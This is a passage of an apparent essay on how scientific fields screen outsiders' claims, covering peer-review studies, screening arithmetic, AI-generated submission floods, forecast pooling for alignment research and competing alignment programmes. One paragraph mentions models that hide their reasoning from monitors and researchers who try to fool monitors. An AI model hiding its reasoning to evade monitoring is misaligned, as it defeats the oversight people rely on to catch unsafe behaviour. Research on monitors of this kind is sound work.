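Rejected outsiders look better than they are because historians are more likely to write about those who turned out to be right. Suppose a field rejects claims from 1,000 outsiders, and ten of them are right. If historians write about half of those who were right and one in a thousand of those who were wrong, readers will hear of five outsiders who were right and about one who was wrong. They might conclude that rejected outsiders are usually right, although 99 per cent of them were wrong.

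The opposite error also occurs, because a correct idea that nobody retests stays on the list of failures. Reading about more famous cases cannot correct either error. A better method is to start with a whole batch of papers, proposals or contest entries and find out what became of them.

### Papers that journals turned down

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. On average, the manuscripts the journals accepted received more citations than those they rejected, and those rejected after review received more than those rejected without it. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

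Both defenders and critics of peer review can cite this result. The 14 papers were under 2 per cent of the total, so an editor who accepted rejected manuscripts at random would rarely have picked one of them. But if citations measure importance, they were the most important papers.

One problem with such comparisons is that rejection itself can reduce a paper's citations, because the journal that eventually publishes it has fewer readers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* avoids this by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that later published them. The rejected manuscripts received only 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the same journal. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examined one journal on the computer simulation of societies. Articles in that journal averaged 34 citations,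 while manuscripts it had rejected and other journals had published averaged 14.

Citations measure attention, however, and a wrong paper can collect many from people who refute it. Most authors in these studies were also professional researchers writing for journals in their own field. The results suggest that editors are right about most rejected papers and sometimes miss the best ones, but don't show how often outsiders are right.

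### How reviewers treat new ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise.

Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the first result can't be due to specialists receiving worse proposals. It contradicts the common suspicion that reviewers favour their own specialism. One explanation is that specialists notice more faults. The result on novelty is harder to interpret. Novelty is a feature of the proposal and wasn't randomly assigned, so the result could reflect either prejudice against new ideas or weaknesses in the novel proposals. To find out, someone would have to fund proposals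 regardless of their scores and see which succeeded.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied what happens to novel work after publication. They examined 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 and counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together. Unlikely combinations counted for more, so a paper citing both a metallurgy journal and a child psychology journal would score highly.

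Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most-cited 1 per cent, but their citation counts also varied more. Recognition came late, and the papers typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive.) Most of the extra citations came from other disciplines. A funder that judges researchers by two or three years of citations will therefore tend to drop some of the work that would have mattered most.

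This is good evidence that the usual measures undervalue novelty. It is weaker evidence about rejected outsiders, because a journal had accepted every article in the sample, and a novel paper can be wrong or come from an insider.

### Where outsiders have done well

The strongest evidence in outsiders' favour comes from contests. Between 2001 and 2005, 26 companies posted 166 scientific problems on the website InnoCentive and offered prizes for solutions. Most of the companies had already tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories, some for several years. Jeppesen and Lakhani analysed the results, which involved more than 12,000 scientists, in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010). Solvers were more likely to win the further their field was from the problem's. Women also did better than men, which the researchers linked to women's position at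 the edge of the scientific establishment.

The companies wanted solutions that worked and judged entries without knowing who had sent them, so reputation could not decide the outcome. But the contests favoured outsiders, because people entered only when they thought they had something to offer, and the companies posted mainly problems that their own specialists had failed to solve. Most of the solvers also had scientific training, but in a different discipline. Their success shows that when insiders are stuck on a well-defined problem, it is worth asking people in other disciplines. Someone who tells a field that its whole approach is mistaken is in a different position, because nobody has asked for the claim and there may be no quick way to test it.

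Some outsiders never submit their work. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs largely because its opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this by comparing the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the speciality, while everyone else published about 8 per cent more. Newcomers to the speciality drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

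Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on funding committees when they died, so they probably weren't blocking rivals directly. It seems more likely that the newcomers stayed away because they expected a poor reception. A study of rejected papers would miss all of them. An outsider here is anyone who had not written papers with the star, which includes many established scientists. The increase also doesn't show that the star was wrong, since a field can benefit from new questions even when its old answers were sound.

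The size of a field may also affect whether new ideas get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed about 90 million papers. In years when a field published more papers, its most-cited works took a larger share of all citations, the list of top papers changed less, and a new paper had less chance of ever joining it. Chu and Evans think that readers with too many papers to read fall back on well-known work. A researcher with more than fifty years in immunology welcomed their argument, in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, as an account of what had gone wrong in that discipline. A stable list could also mean that a mature field has got its foundations right, and citation counts can't show which explanation is correct. If Chu and Evans are right, though, researchers in a large field can ignore a contrarian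 idea without ever having evaluated it.

### A thousand claims

None of these studies gives the base rate, the share of outsiders' claims that are right. This rate surely differs between, say, chemists answering a posted problem and strangers writing to physicists about relativity. But a worked example can show why it matters so much.

Suppose outsiders send a field 1,000 claims, of which ten are right. A quick screening passes 80 per cent of the right claims and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so about eight right claims and 50 wrong ones pass, and two right claims are rejected. Although the screening is quite accurate, only 14 per cent of the claims that pass are right. An expert who studies those claims closely and finds about six wrong ones for every right one may reasonably become impatient with outsiders.

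A looser screen might pass 95 per cent of the right claims and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The table compares the two screens at different base rates.

| Share of claims that are right | Strict screen passes | Looser screen passes | Extra claims to study for each extra right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 right, 50 wrong | 0.95 right, 200 wrong | 1,000 |
| 1% | 8 right, 50 wrong | 9.5 right, 198 wrong | 100 |
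| 10% | 80 right, 45 wrong | 95 right, 180 wrong | 10 |
| 30% | 240 right, 35 wrong | 285 right, 140 wrong | about 3 |

Whether the looser screen is worth using depends on what a right idea is worth and what it costs to study a claim properly. Let p be the base rate, V the value of finding one right idea, and c the cost of studying one claim. If the looser screen passes an extra share a of the right claims and an extra share b of the wrong ones, it pays when

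a × p × V > c × [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

In the example, a and b are both 0.15, so the condition reduces to V > c / p. If a proper study takes an expert two days, a right idea has to be worth more than 200 days of expert time at a base rate of 1 per cent, but only more than 20 days at 10 per cent.

An idea that redirects a field is easily worth 200 days, while a small improvement to a known method rarely is. Looser screening therefore makes most sense when the possible gain is large and the test takes little time or money. This helps explain why so many laboratories tried cold fusion, which was improbable but easy to test.

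The example assumes that the screen rejects correct ideas at random. That assumption may be too favorable to the screen, since the medical journals rejected their 14 most-cited papers and novel grant proposals received low scores. If a screen tends to reject the most original ideas, the two correct ideas it rejects may be worth more than the eight it passes, which strengthens the case for loosening it.

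### What AI-written papers do to the sum

Until recently, writing a plausible paper took weeks, which limited how many anyone could submit. Language models have removed most of that limit.

| Where authors submit | Earlier number | Latest number |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI conference | about half as many (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) |
| ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) |
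| STOC, a conference on the theory of computing | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) |
| arXiv, a public archive of papers | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) |

The AAAI figures come from Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), which adds that the conference needed a programme committee of 28,000 people, three times as many as the year before. Early-career researchers do much of this reviewing, almost always unpaid. The ICLR figures and STOC's earlier total come from STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, and STOC's latest total comes from its published list of submissions. The archive's numbers come from Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which also reports almost 9,000 support tickets that September.

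Suppose AI adds another 1,000 claims to the example, all of them wrong, and they read so smoothly that the quick look now passes 10 per cent of wrong claims instead of 5. The same eight right claims pass, along with 199 wrong ones. The experts have to study about 26 claims to find one that is right, up from seven.

STOC's committee worried that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. An outsider with a good model may therefore be more likely to be right than before, but less able to explain why. In mathematics, this could make outsiders' work more valuable, because reviewers can check a proof without trusting its author. But researchers also attend conferences to learn from one another, and the committee did not want speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

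### Three ways of screening

STOC's rules for 2027 are an experiment. An author can appear on no more than five submissions, and the organisers make the papers and the authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC received 1,665 submissions, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect, though there might have been more without the limits.

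The preprint archive arXiv publishes papers before peer review. According to its *Volunteer Moderators* page, papers get a quick check for whether they are in the right category and likely to interest professional researchers, and the vast majority pass. One moderator told Data & Society that the filter was less "peer review" than "career review". By the moderator's account, a paper claiming that Einstein is wrong usually fails because its author shows no understanding of why the claim is improbable and ignores work that has already addressed it.

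A quick look of this kind works less well when a language model can supply the expected style and references, so arXiv has added stricter rules:

- Since late 2025 it has refused review articles and position papers in computer science unless they have passed peer review elsewhere.
- Since January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough.
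- Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references as an example of the evidence required.
- Since October, each person has been able to submit only two papers a month and have only three under consideration at once.

On LessWrong, the forum where people discuss much alignment research, a staff member reads each new user's first post or comment before it appears. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI-generated text, but lets established users include it under certain conditions. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the forum also publishes what it rejects, usually with a reason, so that anyone can look for good posts that the staff misjudged. The Effective Altruism Forum's milder policy requires writers to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but leaves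 readers to decide what to read.

### Who bears the cost

Critics say that these screens keep out the wrong people. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's monthly limit barely affects organised producers of fake papers, who can take turns submitting, but does affect a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory finishing three papers at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which discourages authors from risking anything unusual. Avasthi also points out that the limit covers every subject, although it was submissions to the archive's AI category that grew more than sixfold in two years. An independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) objects to the endorsement rule, because someone without contacts in a field has to persuade a stranger to vouch for them. The letter proposed a provisional route with internal review, but its author says that arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions"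 without addressing the substance. Before the AI problem arose, Scientific American had reported that some researchers found the archive's moderation opaque and thought it had rejected papers unfairly.

Moderators defend screening on the grounds that a flood of poor papers harms other authors. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Outsiders may be harmed most, because a tired moderator with a few seconds for each paper will tend to rely on a familiar name or university instead of reading the argument.

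The moderators do need to screen submissions, but some of their rules are fairer to outsiders than others. Endorsement depends on whether an author knows someone in the field, which is weak evidence of a paper's quality. The January change mostly affected newcomers at universities. People without an institutional address already needed an endorser, and the change did not make it easier for them to get one. The rule on position papers is a particular problem for contrarians, who may need to argue that researchers in a field are asking the wrong questions before they have results of their own. They can still post such a paper on their own websites, where far fewer specialists will see it.

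STOC's video comes closer to testing the work. It requires no degree or contacts and takes an honest author an afternoon, though it favours fluent speakers. Publishing authors' names is riskier for outsiders. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that outsiders did well when judges could not see who they were, and STOC's reviewers can now see authors' names. The committee had practical reasons for this, such as avoiding conflicts of interest, but a conference could hide the names during a first reading and reveal them afterwards.

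Moderators could also estimate how often they make serious errors by sending a random 200 rejected papers a year to specialists for full review. If the specialists judged four to be sound and important, the estimated error rate would be about 2 per cent of rejections, and the moderators could use that figure in place of the invented ones in the example above. Because LessWrong's record of rejections is public, an outsider could do the same audit there without the forum's permission.

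## Weighing forecasts by non-experts in alignment research

Unlike a disputed proof, which a conference can send to a specialist, a forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, still has to plan around forecasts. A group that expects AI to automate AI research in two years will choose different problems from one that expects it in twenty. AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders, independent writers and now AI systems offer conflicting dates.

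### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice cannot settle the matter from their own knowledge of the subject, but can look at:

- the arguments each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what third parties think of their expertise, including the degrees they hold;
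- their interests and biases;
- their records on earlier questions.

Arguments are more useful in AI forecasting than in many subjects. Goldman thought novices could seldom judge an expert's premises but might notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. He warned that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. But much of the argument about AI timelines is arithmetic, which outsiders can check directly. The physicist titotal needed no expertise in AI to find that the choice of curve largely determined AI 2027's dates.

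Agreement is less useful. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. By Bayes' rule, learning this multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

Suppose X believes a hypothesis, H, and Y agrees. If Y copies X, or would agree 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, Y's opinion adds no evidence. But if Y checks X's reasons, and would agree 80 per cent of the time when H is true and only 40 per cent when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that H is true. Many people who forecast AI read the same METR charts and the same few scenarios, so a hundred similar timelines may contain only a handful of independent judgements. Goldman concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

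He treated credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore weak evidence against someone who says the field's fundamentals are wrong. It also does not certify skill at predicting dates. Superforecasters have demonstrated forecasting skill, but mostly on other subjects.

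Goldman illustrated the test of interests with a study of published reports on cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. In AI, company leaders attract investment by promising rapid progress, safety organisations attract grants by warning of it, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect. The test seldom helps anyone choose between forecasters when all of them have an interest. An interest also does not make a forecast wrong, and company leaders came closer than other groups in Todd's comparison.

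Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Most people today could not say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Novices can therefore identify reliable forecasters without understanding their methods. They can check forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenues in the same way, which makes track records the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for AI. The main weakness of track records is that they cover only short-term questions, which are a weak test of judgement about long-term risks.

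### Scoring a short record

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between what a forecaster said and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

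The table applies the formula to the three benchmark results from the 2022 tournament, treating each as a yes-or-no event that happened.

| Benchmark | Specialists | Squared gap | Superforecasters | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | 0.50 | | 0.77 |

Both groups did worse than a person who said 50 per cent every time, but that comparison depends heavily on how three events turned out. If none of them had happened, the specialists would have scored 0.10 and the superforecasters 0.02, while the constant 50 per cent forecast would still have scored 0.25.

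The three results are also weaker evidence than three unrelated results would be, because all three tests measure language models and faster general progress could easily raise all the scores together. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the chance of all three events would have been 2.3 per cent by the specialists' figures (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) and 0.13 per cent by the superforecasters', so the outcome would favour the specialists by about 17 to 1. If the results always rose or fell together, the chance of all three would be the chance of the least likely one, which was 21.4 per cent for the specialists and 7.2 per cent for the superforecasters. The ratio would then be only 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably between these two and nearer the lower one.

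A good Brier score is also poor evidence that a forecaster takes unlikely disasters seriously enough. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. Until one happens, a forecaster who correctly says 2 per cent will have a worse record than one who says zero. Even after fifty years with one catastrophe, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.0196 and 0.0200.

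### Pooling forecasts

Researchers can combine forecasts instead of picking one forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. A plain median gives every forecaster the same influence, but pooling forecasts in log-odds lets a researcher give some sources more weight than others.

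The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The pooled probability P comes from the weighted average of the logarithms of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

The weights w add up to 1. Using logarithms makes the difference between 1 and 0.1 per cent count for a lot, as it should when the event is a disaster. That difference would barely change an ordinary average.

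Suppose a panel of experts gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will automate AI research by a certain date, superforecasters give 10 per cent, and an outsider with a good record gives 60 per cent.

| Source | Probability | Log-odds | Weight | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 20% | −1.39 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Superforecasters | 10% | −2.20 | 0.2 | −0.44 |
| Outsider | 60% | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
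| Pooled | 27% | −1.01 | 1.0 | −1.01 |

The answer depends heavily on the weights:

| Expert panel | Superforecasters | Outsider | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 38% |

No formula gives the right weights, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the forecasts can get almost any answer between 10 and 60 per cent. It is safer to write down the weights beforehand, based on each source's record on similar questions.

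The result also depends on who counts as a separate source. With equal weights, the three forecasts pool to 26 per cent. If the superforecasters mostly borrowed the experts' reasoning, the two groups should count as one source, and the pooled forecast rises to 33 per cent. If instead two more outsiders adopt the first outsider's forecast of 60 per cent, weighting all five forecasts equally gives 38 per cent, even though the two additions contain no new information.

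Averaging can also be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 per cent, and each reaches 80 per cent after studying separate evidence. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The pooling formula would give 80 per cent. For AI timelines, where most forecasters share most of their evidence, averaging is usually more accurate than multiplying the odds in this way.

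### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now supply forecasts too. Some early papers reported that AI had beaten superforecasters, but they tested it on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* discounts such tests because the answers can leak into the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses questions that are still open. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, written when superforecasters led on ForecastBench, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger contrasted two guesses about when AI would catch up. Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two.

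Cowen was closer. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was correcting for the gap with a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

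Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to claims of this kind. In February, its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported superforecasters' complaints that many questions concerned weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps most. They also complained that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass by luck. In reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though they do better in teams. It added that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so later systems might also be copying the market.

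Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but anyone can check these objections, and the one about the old baseline is sound. Still, a more recent comparison agrees with the institute's. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between its professional forecasters and AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin that could easily be chance. A year earlier the margin was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that Metaculus professionals are not its superforecasters, but the best people and the best systems now seem about level on ordinary questions.

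AI progress is an unusual forecasting question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it solved one. If AI forecasters make the same mistake as human ones, counting them as an extra source in a pool will make the mistake look better supported.

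They also did much worse about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Alignment researchers often need answers to such questions, for example when they want to know what a new safety rule would change. But people can use these weaknesses as an excuse to reject forecasts they dislike. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two systems how likely a US-China treaty to slow AI was, a treaty his own movement was working for. They put the chance at 1 and 2.2 per cent. He decided that the question was probably outside their competence, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview.

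### Which forecasters for which questions

Domain knowledge should count most when the answer depends on how a system works. People who have built monitors and tried to fool them are best placed to judge whether a monitor will catch a model that hides its reasoning. A superforecaster can estimate how often such safeguards have failed elsewhere, but will not know which attacks researchers have already tried. An outsider with interactional expertise, who can discuss the research fluently without having done it, may still spot a bad argument.

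Trend-reading should count most for quantities that people have measured for years, such as time horizons, revenue and computing power. In the 2022 tournament, even the pooled forecasts did not clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. Specialists can make such forecasts worse by adjusting a trend because the result seems absurd. But Nardo (2026) warns in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's abilities well by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts have a poorer record on politics, the economy and culture, which increasingly determine what happens with AI.

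In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median specialist gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups then estimated the chance again, supposing that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent, so seeing AI do this would remove most of the disagreement.

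The AI specialists gave a median probability of over 18 per cent to each of several extreme societal events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent. Supposing that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster did not close the gap. This was a small pilot, and only one of the eight specialists had a doctorate in computer science. Still, AI specialists are also outsiders in energy supply and disaster response, so their greater knowledge of AI is a weak reason to prefer their forecasts on those subjects.

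Other questions are about values. People who agree that a project has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to go ahead, and AI researchers have no special authority to decide that for the people who would bear the risk. Values also affect judgements that look technical. Díaz and Smith cite research in which experts from different communities labelled the same hate-speech data in significantly different ways, and other research that found AI developers' values differed from the public's. The public therefore has its own standing to say which risks are acceptable and what AI systems should be allowed to do. Its timeline forecasts deserve no extra weight as a result, but their poor record is no reason to ignore what the public wants.

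### How far to defer to experts

The tournament's results support deferring to specialists, since they did best on the AI questions and the public did worst overall. Deference also guards against confirmation bias, because a researcher free to choose among hundreds of outsiders will probably find one who agrees with them and can then describe the choice as open-mindedness.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that under uncertainty experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. The public's tournament results count against the general claim. AI forecasting provides a better argument against deferring to experts, because AI researchers' errors about mathematics mostly ran in one direction and their dates for full automation changed by decades with the wording of the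 question. Goldman worried about biases that affect a whole field because agreement among its members then conceals the error.

The experts' forecast is still the best starting point. An outsider's forecast deserves substantial weight if the outsider has done well on similar questions and has published arguments that experts have tried and failed to rebut. A famous name or a vivid scenario is not enough, and even a strong outsider's forecast should usually shift the pooled forecast rather than replace it.

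Deferring to the consensus becomes harmful if everyone does it. When researchers report the consensus as their own opinion, the next survey counts their answers as new evidence, and the field becomes more confident without learning anything. A researcher can avoid this by writing down a forecast before looking at anyone else's, publishing it, and then acting on the pooled forecast.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

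If powerful AI arrives later than expected, alignment researchers will have hurried some work and neglected slower projects. If it arrives earlier, they may have no working safeguards when people need them. Suppose early preparation costs C, lack of preparation would cost L, and preparation would prevent that loss. Preparing is then worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C / L

where p is the probability of early arrival. If the loss would be ten times the cost, any probability above 10 per cent justifies preparing. Every pooled forecast in the table of weights, from 16 to 38 per cent, passes that test, so people who disagree about whom to trust can still agree to start. If the loss would be only three times the cost, the threshold is 33 per cent and the choice of weights decides the matter.

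Dividing a budget is more sensitive to the forecast. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a scenario adds the same amount of benefit, and that this amount is twice as large for early arrival as for late. The best share for early arrival is then

2p / (2p + (1 − p))

A forecast of 16 per cent puts 28 per cent of the budget into faster work, a forecast of 27 per cent puts in 43 per cent, and a forecast of 38 per cent puts in 55 per cent. Even the highest forecast leaves 45 per cent for slower work, such as training students and developing theory.

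Being late does more harm than being early, but that should affect these decisions, not the forecast. A researcher who believes the probability is 27 per cent but announces 50 to be safe will mislead colleagues who then add their own safety margin. Repeated false alarms would also make later warnings less believable. Individuals have to weigh the decision differently, because a laboratory can move money back next year, while a student who abandons a degree over a two-year timeline may not be able to return.

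Groups can also agree in advance on what would change their plans. One candidate, from METR's pilot, is AI that outperforms people on month-long research projects. A group could decide now how much of its budget it would move if that happened, and how much it would move back if that had not happened by the end of 2028.

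## Keeping alignment research open to rival theories

A forecast can be checked when its date arrives, but a group that plans around a theory may never find out so clearly whether it was right, and meanwhile it can keep hiring people who share the theory. Alignment research began largely outside academic AI, and AI researchers once ignored it. It now has its own funders, forums and career advisers, and the leading laboratories employ teams to do it, so the field is established enough that its own researchers can ignore outsiders.

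### The main programmes

Some alignment researchers look for mathematical theories of agency. They try to work out how any system with goals would behave, so that their conclusions will hold for machines nobody has built yet.

Others develop training methods for current models. In the best-known method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. People can't reliably judge answers they don't understand, so researchers also study debate, in which one AI system defends an answer against another's challenges and a person picks the winner. Researchers can test such methods on questions that are too hard for the supervisor but not for an expert, who then checks the result.

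Interpretability researchers study a network's internal computations to find out how it reaches its answers.

Figures for each programme's share of money, jobs and papers are scarce, but there are signs of which programmes have grown. In September 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind by writing that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes the team's work as training Claude and testing and overseeing its behaviour. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one researcher complained that many of the "old guard" had given up on a fundamental theory of intelligence, and that the next generation might give up on it without knowing what it was. Theory may have lost ground because it produced too little, or because laboratories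 prefer to pay for work they can use on their next model, but this evidence doesn't establish the reason.

### What counts as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked. In practice, though, researchers often apply one of two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception covers mainly disasters that future systems might cause, and pushes work on bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins. The Engineering Conception covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence.

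Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that the Catastrophic Conception leads to gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on a current model, but only one might present its results as a way to control future systems. The researchers who make that claim will mostly be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception, so the field will favour them for their beliefs rather than their experiments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to support work without that framing, conferences to accept both kinds of research, and laboratories to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams.

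Their evidence, mainly definitions and mission statements, shows how people describe the field, but not how many papers or grant applications reviewers have rejected for addressing the wrong harm. Their argument that a broad definition would prevent more harm also depends on researchers in a broad field ranking projects purely on merit. A narrow field need not lead to neglect of other harms if other fields deal with them, just as a cancer charity does not cause neglect of heart disease.

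One objection is that a broader field would do less to prevent catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, but not automatically. They suspect it does not deserve it. So the disagreement is about how likely catastrophes are and how much research can do to prevent them, which no definition can settle.

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the community's origins to the ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time), existential risk and AI safety itself. It describes how these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student could use all of these and find a job without meeting anyone who rejects the field's premises. Tech Policy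 Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on this account and argues that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

However, a shared culture is weak evidence of entrenchment, because every new field must recruit people and Kuhn thought progress required shared commitments. The journal issue that carried the paper also criticised more established researchers. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that a small group of rich industrialists seemed to limit what people could say in mainstream computer science publications. A better test of entrenchment is how researchers respond when a favourite idea gives bad results, and this has happened in interpretability.

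### The hope of reading a network

Interpretability researchers at first hoped to explain neural networks completely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper that compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If researchers could do that, they might find dangerous behaviour before it occurred.

One obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons could represent cats as (1, 0), cars as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for cars and music, but the two values together distinguish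 them.

To recover such patterns, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds the first network's activations (the outputs of its neurons) from a long list of patterns, or features, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the rebuilt set of activations, each d is a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. A common version of the training minimises

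|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x is the original set of activations and λ is the penalty for using features. Researchers hoped that the features would turn out to be the network's own concepts. But a low total shows only that a few features can rebuild the activations, and different sets of features might do that equally well.

### A prediction that failed

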